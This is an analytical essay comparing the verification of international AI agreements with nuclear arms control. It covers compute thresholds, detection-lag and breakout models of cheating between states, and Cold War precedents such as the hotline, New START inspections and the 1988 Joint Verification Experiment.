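# Verification and coalitions in international AI agreements, compared with arms control and nuclear non-proliferation

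## What an international AI agreement is and what it means to verify one

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states about how they, and the companies under their jurisdiction, develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). It can range from a paragraph in a summit communiqué to a treaty with its own inspectors. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose models. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models.

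Governments are interested in international AI agreements because the risks of AI cross borders. A model that helps someone design a pathogen endangers people well outside the country that trained it, and a government that slows its own developers for safety may let a rival take the lead. More than 20 nations, including the United States and China, acknowledged the shared risk in the 2023 Bletchley Declaration (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

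It is much easier for states to acknowledge a shared risk than to hold back because of it. A state that accepts a limit wants evidence that its rivals are keeping to it too, and verification provides that evidence. The state also wants assurance that countries outside the agreement will not take over the work it has given up, so the coalition (the group of states that accept a commitment together) matters as much as the text. Arms control negotiators have struggled with both problems for decades. Although AI models are very different from missiles, the arms control record is the best evidence available.

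*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides an AI agreement into the rules the parties accept, an institution that applies them and settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms that check and enforce compliance. An agreement can have one of these without the others. For example, the Biological Weapons Convention contains a sweeping ban but no formal inspection process.

### Four kinds of commitment

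How much a second state can check depends first of all on what the commitment binds.

A statement of principles commits a government to an aim. A typical example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, signed by ministers from 27 nations and the European Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, class it as coordination, meaning that the signatories acknowledge a common view and then act separately, if they act at all. Another state can check that the text exists and who signed it, but little else, because almost no conduct would clearly contradict a shared intention to use AI for good. Even a specific promise can be hard to verify. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the facts that would confirm this are inside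 each country's command system, where the other cannot look.

A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow is the standard example. A state can check whether the other side answers and whether a promised notice arrives. If no notice arrives, it cannot easily tell whether nothing happened or the other side chose not to report it. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) puts the AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 in this category, since neither comes with verification or enforcement. States can also drop such measures easily. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed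 forces under the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building arrangement.

A duty to report goes further, because it fixes in advance what a state must disclose and when. New START, the last treaty on American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required regular exchanges of data on each side's arsenal. A second state can check that a report arrives on time and compare it with what it knows from other sources, but it is much harder to establish whether the report leaves anything out. A government also cannot report what it does not know. According to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian newspaper article on the new US-China channel, no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The United States could therefore accept a duty to report without having the domestic law it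 needs to fulfil it.

A limit on capability restricts what a state may possess or do. It might cap the number of launchers, ban nerve agents, or prohibit training runs above a given size. How well another state can check compliance depends on what is limited. Missile silos are relatively easy to check because they are large and do not move. An AI model's capability cannot be seen from outside, and even its developer cannot be sure of it before training ends, so most proposals limit an input to the model that is easier to count.

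One agreement can combine several of these. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit the largest training runs, require approval and monitoring for mid-sized ones, and not restrict smaller ones. The researchers who wrote it work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until it is safe to do so.

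### Training runs, AI chips and data centres

A modern AI model consists of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run sets the weights. The computer passes data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats this an enormous number of times. The result is a file that anyone who has it can copy. Running the finished model to answer questions is called inference.

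AI chips are processors that carry out the required arithmetic in parallel. Analysts commonly measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100-equivalents cost about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. Frontier training needs thousands of these chips, housed in data centres that supply power, cooling and fast connections. Koopmanschap and Barten collect figures showing that a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws roughly 10 megawatts around the clock and fits into about 2,000 square metres.

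Compute is the processing used to train or run a model, and it is usually measured in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which an agreement requires a state to declare, monitor or stop a training run. If one H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a generous round figure, then 10,000 of them perform 10²⁵ operations in about twelve days.

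*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) names compute, data and algorithms as the primary drivers of AI progress. Data and algorithms are information, which can be carried on a memory stick or in a researcher's head, but compute depends on chips, which are physical objects. AI chips are expensive and specialised, and their supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Negotiators looking for something to regulate that is scarce and countable, like the enriched uranium in nuclear agreements, therefore tend to settle on chips. The comparison is limited because the same chips also run ordinary commercial services.

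Proposals disagree widely about how much training compute to allow. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four specify a limit and the others leave it open. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor it from 10²² FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and colleagues, would prohibit it above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre, would set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP and require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest ceiling is a thousandth of the loosest, and developers have already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

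A limit on total computation is hard to enforce on its own, because a small cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough. The same draft treaty therefore also bans concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Using the round figure above, 16 chips would cross the monitoring threshold in about a week and reach the prohibited range in about two years.

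Compute is a proxy for what governments worry about. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) points out that a cap on training compute would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it. Scher and colleagues accept this, and expect models trained at their own proposed limit to be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time any agreement takes effect. They propose also restricting some AI research, which is far harder to verify than a data center. This is a serious weakness in compute rules. They can still be useful, but a threshold that nobody revises will cover less of the danger every year.

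### Monitoring, verification, compliance and enforcement

People use these four words loosely, but an example shows how much their meanings differ. The example is a rule that each state must declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP on its territory before the run begins. No such rule is in force between states, and the threshold comes from the two proposals that start licensing at that level.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does. Under this rule, a second state would receive the declarations, photograph data centres from orbit, follow chip sales and read whatever the developers publish. It would not yet have judged whether the party is complying.

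Verification means using the monitored information to judge whether a party keeps a stated rule. Suppose the declaring state lists nine training runs. Its rival has to decide whether those nine were as described, and whether there was a tenth. Checking the nine is easier because inspectors know which buildings to visit and which records to ask for. To rule out a tenth, they must search for undeclared chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this search to fail before any other part of the system as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors can also mistake permitted work for a violation, because a data centre at full power can look much the same from outside whether it is training an undeclared model or doing inference for paying customers.

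The rule's wording also determines what must be verified. Developers often take a finished model and train it further. If this post-training does not count toward the compute limit, a state can stay under the limit on paper by doing part of the training as post-training. Scher and colleagues give post-training a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

Compliance means keeping the rule, whether or not anyone can prove it. For example, Russia halted New START inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, yet both countries said they would continue to observe the treaty's numerical limits. They may well have done so, but Wasil and colleagues note that the loss of verification made this harder to confirm. A state can also break the rule unintentionally, if a company on its territory starts a large run and tells no one. Compliance covers only what the rule requires,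 so a government that declares a run of 10²⁸ FLOP as required has complied with this one, which sets no limit on the size of a run.

Enforcement is what the other parties do to stop or punish a breach, and it is often handled by a different body from the one that verifies compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, has no authority to punish a violation, but it can report one to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Finke finds two models of enforcement in the literature on AI. In one, a violation leads to sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, as with other treaties. In the other, the parties jointly hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Finke assumes that these keys will not exist, which makes damage to a state's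 reputation the main reason to comply. That seems the safer assumption for now, but it means that even excellent verification of the declaration rule might document a violation without leading to an adequate response.

### The agreements used for comparison

The following agreements supply most of the historical evidence on how such arrangements hold up.

- The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, in force since 1970) bars most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the IAEA inspects their civilian nuclear programmes.
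- SALT I (1972) froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers, which each side counted by national technical means: its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence.
- The INF Treaty (1987) eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, with inspectors on site, and ended in 2019.
- START (in force from 1994) and New START (from 2011) cut strategic nuclear arsenals under inspections and data exchange; New START expired in February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.
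- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC, in force since 1997) bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate that can visit a suspected site at short notice.
- The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, in force since 1975) bans biological weapons; the Soviet Union ran a secret programme in violation of it until defectors exposed it.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT, 1996) bans all nuclear explosions and has a worldwide network of sensors, but it has never entered into force.
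- The 2015 Iran nuclear deal limited Iran's nuclear programme, under close IAEA inspection, in return for relief from sanctions; the United States withdrew in 2018.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No agreement in force verifies a limit on frontier AI. The existing arrangements are of the kinds that a second state is least able to check. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race towards superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), responding in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, welcomed such calls but said the situation required practical solutions. The US-China incident channel dates from the same month. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would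 follow an alert.

Later in November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to the US Treasury Secretary, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) On the same trip, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI but soon afterwards spoke of common guardrails with China, according to *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia*, an opinion article in the Italian newspaper il Giornale.

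The White House Accord of 29 September, which is sometimes mentioned in discussions of international AI agreements, is between the US government and six American companies. It binds no other state, and IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* reports that it creates no enforceable requirements within the United States.

International limits on AI exist only as proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that the United States and China negotiate a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves, on the model of the SALT treaties. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope for the moment that the two countries will accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της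 τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes a new international body to set AI standards as the realistic option in the near term.

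## When mutual restraint is worth keeping

A government will accept a limit on its own AI development only if it expects to do better under the agreement than without one, and its rival must expect the same. The bargaining range is the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Suppose the state with the leading AI industry would accept any cap on training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, because a lower cap would hold back its own industry too much. Its rival would accept any cap up to 10²⁷ FLOP, because a higher one would hardly slow the leader. Every cap between the two figures lies in the bargaining range. If the leader insisted on at least 10²⁸ FLOP, the range would be empty and better inspection would not help. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that verification cannot create an interest in restraint that the parties do not already share.

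Even when some terms would be acceptable to all sides, states face two problems. They have to agree on which terms to adopt, though each prefers different ones, and then keep to them, though each could gain by cheating while the other complies. In early 1963, for example, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a comprehensive nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The talks failed to produce a comprehensive ban, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

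### Why patience cuts both ways

In the 1980s some political scientists argued that rivals can cooperate without a world government if they deal with each other repeatedly and care enough about the future. Each would keep its word because if it cheated, it would lose the other's future cooperation. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this explanation of how states keep a deal but thought it neglected how they reach one.

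1. Almost any subject allows several deals that both states prefer to no deal, and the states rank those deals differently.
2. They must settle on one deal before they can begin to enforce it.
3. They will bargain seriously only over deals that they expect to hold. If nobody could detect or punish cheating, the talks will be vague or insincere, or will never start.
4. The more a state values the future, the more it fears losing later cooperation, so more deals will hold.
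5. The more a state values the future, the more it also gains from better terms, because it will enjoy them for years. Waiting for those terms costs it less too, since a benefit next year counts for almost as much as one now.
6. Patient states therefore find an agreement easier to keep and may find it harder to reach.

Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Only two deals are available, each state prefers a different one, and both bear the costs of having no agreement until one gives in. In his numerical example, winning the better deal raises a state's gain from agreement by a fifth, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The expected wait is then one year in the slowest outcome the model allows. The wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so it would be two years at 5 per cent and ten years at 1 per cent. If the states do not know each other's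 costs, the one that suffers less without an agreement holds out longer and is more likely to get its terms. But a lopsided deal is harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

The weak point is the assumption that only two deals are possible. Real negotiators can agree on terms in between, and Fearon concedes that bargaining theory then gives no clear answer about delay. Long standoffs remain possible when neither side knows how badly the other needs a deal, because each can hold out to prove that it can withstand delay.

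Fearon's main historical case is the early Cold War. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused on-site inspection, and American officials said this made arms limits unenforceable. Fearon thinks this was only part of the reason. John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wanted to wait because he expected better terms later. In June 1955 he wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and he called the resulting bargaining advantage "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished".

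Serious bargaining began in the 1960s, on subjects where each side could monitor the other from outside its territory. Both could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which made the 1963 ban on them almost self-enforcing. Satellites later allowed both to detect missile launchers too, and the hard questions in SALT I became which missiles to count and where each side could place its missile defences.

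The political scientist Matthew Evangelista reads the 1950s differently. He concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably have reached, which would mean that the bargaining range was empty. Fearon replies that Eisenhower and Dulles did see the race as costly and expected to gain something by enduring it. The memo supports Fearon on Dulles, but a single document cannot establish what a whole government would have accepted.

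If Fearon is right, an AI treaty meant to last for decades could be the hardest kind to negotiate, because its first terms might lock in which side leads. A short agreement with a set date for renegotiation would lower the stakes. But each side would also have less future cooperation to lose by cheating, so the parties would need to detect cheating sooner for the agreement to hold.

### How long cheating can go unnoticed

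Fearon's condition for an enforceable deal is easiest to follow with time divided into quarters of a year. In each quarter a state receives *c* if both sides show restraint, *d* if it cheats while the other still complies, and *r* if both are racing. Because cheating is tempting and racing is wasteful, *d* > *c* > *r*. The discount factor *D* is the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter. The detection lag *T* is the number of quarters between the start of a violation and the moment others can act on it. From then on, both sides race forever.

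A state that never cheats receives *c* every quarter, which is worth

c + cD + cD² + … = c / (1 − D).

A state that cheats receives *d* for *T* quarters and *r* from then on, which is worth

[d(1 − Dᵀ) + rDᵀ] / (1 − D).

Restraint is worth keeping if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − D) gives c ≥ d(1 − Dᵀ) + rDᵀ, and rearranging gives

Dᵀ ≥ (d − c) / (d − r).

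The numerator is a state's gain per quarter from cheating, and the denominator is its loss per quarter once the other side finds out and the race resumes.

With illustrative values of c = 3, d = 5, r = 1 and D = 0.9, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. Nobody has measured the real values. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48, the agreement holds with a detection lag of up to six quarters and fails at seven. A discount factor of 0.9 per quarter reduces a payoff's value by about a third each year, which looks steep for a government. But it also has to account for the chance that the agreement collapses for an unrelated reason, such as an election. With a discount factor of 0.95, the tolerable lag rises to 13 quarters, and with 0.8 it falls to three.

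The condition assumes that the injured state will start racing again. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines this assumption with a model in which a leader and a follower six months behind have both paused frontier development. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must find out and restart before the follower draws level. The leader gains from restarting only if the influence it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and danger of a race. Under Gan's illustrative payoffs, the leader does gain, and the follower will comply even if the chance of detecting a secret advance in time is only 32 per cent. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even when it would fail to detect about two in three secret advances in time.

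Time works against such a pause. Both sides keep installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. In Gan's example the follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months a year later and 5.7 months after two years. Shorter windows require more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either side. The exact date depends on assumed inputs. (A decline in the compute needed for a given capability would be a further strain.)

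### A breakout that could settle the race

Many sceptics of AI agreements reject the assumption made so far, that cheating gives only a temporary advantage, which ends when the race resumes. A state that broke out, meaning that it moved from compliance to a prohibited capability before others could respond, might gain a lead that no rival could ever reverse. If it expected such a lead to protect it from punishment, the threat of punishment would not deter it.

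A small change to the formula shows how much damage this does. Let *p* be the probability that cheating succeeds for good, and let *W* be the average payoff per quarter if it does, counted from the day the cheating starts. With probability 1 − p the cheat ends up back in the race as before, with an average payoff *V* equal to d(1 − Dᵀ) + rDᵀ. Restraint now holds only if

c ≥ pW + (1 − p)V, or p ≤ (c − V) / (W − V).

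If W is 20 and the other numbers stay the same, a detection lag of four quarters gives a V of about 2.38, and restraint fails once *p* exceeds about 3.5 per cent.

| Detection lag (quarters) | Average payoff if cheating does not succeed for good | Chance of lasting success above which restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 2.38 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 2.87 | 0.7% |
| 7 | 3.09 | fails even at zero |

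These figures are also illustrative, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact size of the prize. If the prize is large enough, even a small chance of winning it outweighs a good agreement. The same is true in Gan's game, where a successful breakout is worth 3.2 and cooperation is worth 2.5. If the payoff for a successful breakout rises to 20 and the other payoffs stay the same, the chance of detection needed to deter the follower rises from 32 per cent to 92 per cent.

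Nuclear arms control had an easier starting point. By the time of SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union could each absorb an attack and still destroy the other. A few hundred extra missiles would not have let either side disarm its rival, so *p* was close to zero for any violation that could escape notice for a year or two. Daley argues that some strategic arms agreements rested partly on this acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race may offer nothing comparable if it might end in a lasting monopoly. The timing fits his argument, since the United States held out while it was well ahead and accepted limits on missiles once the Soviet Union had caught up. But satellites became available in the same period, so it is unclear how much was due to parity.

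Parity may even be harmful in AI. Equal nuclear arsenals allowed both sides to retaliate, but if two states have equal AI models, either might be able to take the lead with one secret training run. In Gan's model, an agreement between equals is never sustainable if a six-month lead is decisive, and lasts about a year if a twelve-month lead is needed. Finke also expects states' incentives to sign to depend heavily on the gap between the leading state and the next.

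### What could still make restraint pay

Some replies to the objection propose ways to lower *p*. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses agreements in which hardware would confirm compliance in near real time. A state would then have to complete its decisive move extremely quickly, perhaps within hours, which is a good reason to think *p* would be small under such a system, if anyone can build it. But in the worked example, restraint fails when *p* is above about 10.5 per cent, even if detection is instant.

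A lead gained by cheating can also be temporary. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the frozen leader. But the leader, which does research much faster, restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced systems first. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if it can use its lead while it lasts. People who make the lasting-lead objection need to explain what the follower would do in that time. Sabotaging the leader's programme is one possible answer, and continuing to do slightly better research is a much weaker one.

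Uncertainty about who would win also favours restraint, because a renewed race might end in the rival's permanent victory. This is a better argument than telling a government that its chance of winning is low, since a chance of 4 per cent is enough to tempt it. A government that dreads the rival's permanent victory more than it values its own should value a race at much less than the 1 assumed above. If *r* falls from 1 to −5, the threshold for *p* at a lag of four quarters rises from 3.5 to about 21 per cent.

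The remaining reply is that the winner might lose control of what it built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both states, whoever caused it. If both fear catastrophe enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does, but if both fear it too little, they race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, each may be willing to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive.

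The worked example gives a similar result if a breakout is as likely to end in a loss of control, worth −20, as in a lasting victory, worth 20. The two cancel out, so cheating is not worthwhile at any value of *p*.

This is the strongest of the replies, but it depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited. Their evidence that it is growing consists largely of open letters, expert statements and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Finke assumes that states willing to sign would see AI as a risk comparable to that of nuclear war in the 1960s.

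Fear of losing control can also undermine an agreement by making the threat to resume racing less credible. In the scenario on which Gan bases his model, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would stay paused even after a violation, so a follower who knows this is not deterred by the prospect of being caught. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. If Gan lowers the risk to 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation is then worth so little that the agreement lasts only a few days at his standard monitoring cost. Governments therefore seem to need to fear a race enough to want a pause, but not so much that they would never resume racing.

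### Warning instead of a cap

States that cannot agree to stop developing more capable AI might still agree not to surprise each other. Daley describes a bargain in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let a joint body monitor it. Neither would have to limit how capable its models became, but each would get time to prepare for what the other was building and could avoid an expensive emergency mobilisation prompted by rumours.

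A warning agreement requires less of a state than a cap does, so the state gains less by breaking it. Suppose that mutual warning is worth 1.5 a quarter to a state, concealment 1.8 and an unannounced race 1. The fraction in Fearon's condition falls to 0.375, and with D = 0.9 the agreement can withstand a lag of nine quarters. That figure overstates the acceptable lag, because a warning that arrives two years late is useless. Daley makes the same point about a regime that discovers a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

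The lasting-lead objection also applies to mutual warning. Daley thinks warning is plausible if both sides expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the burden of emergency mobilisation outweighs the benefit of secrecy. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the side that is behind would welcome warning, but the leader would have no reason to give it. Warning is therefore a realistic first step between rivals who are unsure how much a lead is worth, but it offers little to a government that is confident of winning.

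### What American and Chinese leaders said in 2026

Dulles would have recognised Trump's reason for resisting limits. When Trump and Xi agreed on the AI incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his speech against "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence", as Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He also described the technology as almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. A president with that view assigns a high value to *r* and expects losing control to do little harm.

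Xi has been more favourable to rules. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that in the summer Xi called for AI to be "always under human control", with more laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated his call for human control to Trump in Shenzhen and asked for closer coordination against security risks. None of these statements includes a limit on what China would build. Fearon's model would also predict such statements from a state that is behind and would benefit from slowing the leader, so they are weak evidence that China would accept a cap on itself.

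The practical commitments are closer to Daley's warning bargain. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, alongside the incident channel. He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. After the summit he told CNBC that Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Even the testing exchange falls short of Daley's bargain, because neither side has agreed to declare its training runs.

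In these statements, neither leader accepted a limit on the capability of his own country's models. That could mean no deal would be acceptable to both governments, or that both are holding out for better terms. Public statements are poor evidence of which is true, because a government that would reject every deal has reason to say much the same things as one waiting for a better offer.

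## What rival governments tell each other, and when it can be believed

A government's statements about its AI programme raise the same difficulty as its statements about which deals it would accept. If a government with something to hide would say the same thing, the listener learns little from the statement, however sincere it sounds.

### Talk, costly signals and checkable disclosure

Unverified talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener cannot check. For example, China might tell the United States that none of its companies was training a model above some limit, when no American could inspect the data centres. Such talk can still be useful when neither side gains by lying. Two ship captains in fog both want to avoid a collision, so each can believe what the other says about his course.

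Negotiators often gain by lying. Fearon explained why in an earlier article, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each state knows more than its rivals about its own strength and its resolve (how much it would endure to get its way), and it can gain by misstating either. For example, a leading state that would accept a cap as low as 10²⁶ FLOP may get a higher one by convincing its rival that it would walk out over anything below 5 × 10²⁶.

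A state may overstate or understate its capability, depending on what it wants. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In September 1961 US intelligence analysts, drawing on satellite photographs, estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. A state that is breaking a rule has a motive to understate its capability, as the Soviet Union did when it hid its biological weapons programme.

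A costly signal is an action that would lose an insincere government more than it gained. Suppose that being believed is worth 2 to a state. If an honest state must give up 1 to send a signal and a cheating state must give up 3, only the honest state will send it. If both must give up 1, both will send it and the listener learns nothing. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and did not resume for about 18 months, while the United States went on testing. This looked like a large sacrifice, but the Reagan administration replied that Moscow had hurried through a series of tests beforehand, which would have meant that it gave up little by pausing. Costly signals often have this problem, because the listener has to guess how much the sender gave up.

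Checkable disclosure is a claim that comes with a way to test it. A government that lists its missile silos while its rival's satellites are overhead risks being caught if it leaves one out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that when a claim can be proved, silence can be informative too. Suppose a country's largest training run could be 10²⁴, 10²⁵, 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ FLOP, its rival fears the larger ones, and the country can prove the true figure. A country at 10²⁴ will prove it. Silence then implies at least 10²⁵, so a country at 10²⁵ will also want to prove its figure, and so on up to the largest. The argument fails if the proof would expose other secrets or if the government might not know the figure itself, and both conditions are likely in AI.

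### From hotline to joint test

Forms of exchange between rival governments in which the sender reveals more also tend to let the receiver confirm more.

| Form of exchange | What the sender reveals | What the receiver can check | Cold War example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Its own account of an event, if it chooses to give one | Only what it can see from other sources | Washington–Moscow link, 1963 |
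| Incident notice | That a particular event has happened or may cause danger | Whether the notice matches what its own people saw | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 |
| Advance declaration | A planned activity, with date and place | Whether the activity takes place as described | Missile launch notices, 1988 |
| Data exchange | Numbers and locations for a whole class of objects | Totals, and samples that inspectors choose | START, 1994 |
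| Joint technical testing | How well a measuring method works on the real object | The measurement itself | Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 |

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline, a teletype link set up in 1963, to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Moscow didn't have to rely on his word, because the Soviet navy was watching the American fleet and could see whether the aircraft did anything else. The line was much less useful when the receiver disputed the facts. War on the Rocks recounts that Barack Obama used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election, which Russia has always denied.

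The Incidents at Sea Agreement covered conduct that both sides saw for themselves. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range and sometimes collided. The agreement banned simulated attacks on the other side's ships and required advance notice of exercises that might endanger navigation. It did not limit the size of either navy, which made it easier to accept. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. Each side would have recognized a badly false account, because its own crew had watched the same near miss. AI incidents rarely have witnesses from both sides, so the agreement is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

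In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, located in the US State Department and the Soviet Ministry of Defence, according to War on the Rocks. The centres' staff handled routine notices as well as emergencies. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gave at least 24 hours' notice of any test launch of a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Early-warning satellites could detect the launches, so each side could tell if the other had failed to announce one. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, where satellites cannot reveal a missing notice.

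Under New START, each side could check the data it received from the other by making up to 18 inspections a year to compare the declared figures with what was at a base. The inspectors saw only a small sample, but the host did not know which sites they would choose, so any false entry might be discovered.

### Two experiments that preceded agreement

Joint technical testing sits at the far end of the scale, and two Cold War cases show what it can do.

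In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to measure a test. Seismologists estimate the yield *Y* of an explosion from the magnitude *m* of the shock it sends through the earth, using a relation of the form

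m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

The constant *a* depends on the geology. The rock under the American site in Nevada absorbs more of the shock than the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so an analyst who applied the Nevada constant to a Soviet test would overestimate its size. If the constants for the two sites differed by 0.3, the estimate would be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 250 kilotons. American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and seismologists argued for years about the size of the correction.

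In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near Semipalatinsk, and American scientists began recording there that summer. The governments followed with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. They used seismometers, which the Soviets preferred, and a method called CORRTEX, which the Americans preferred. In CORRTEX, technicians lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the rate at which it shortens gives the yield.

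The two governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiment let each side measure the other's explosion without relying on the other's word. But each host had announced its explosion and was cooperating, so the experiment's success was little evidence of how well verification would work on a test that a government was trying to hide.

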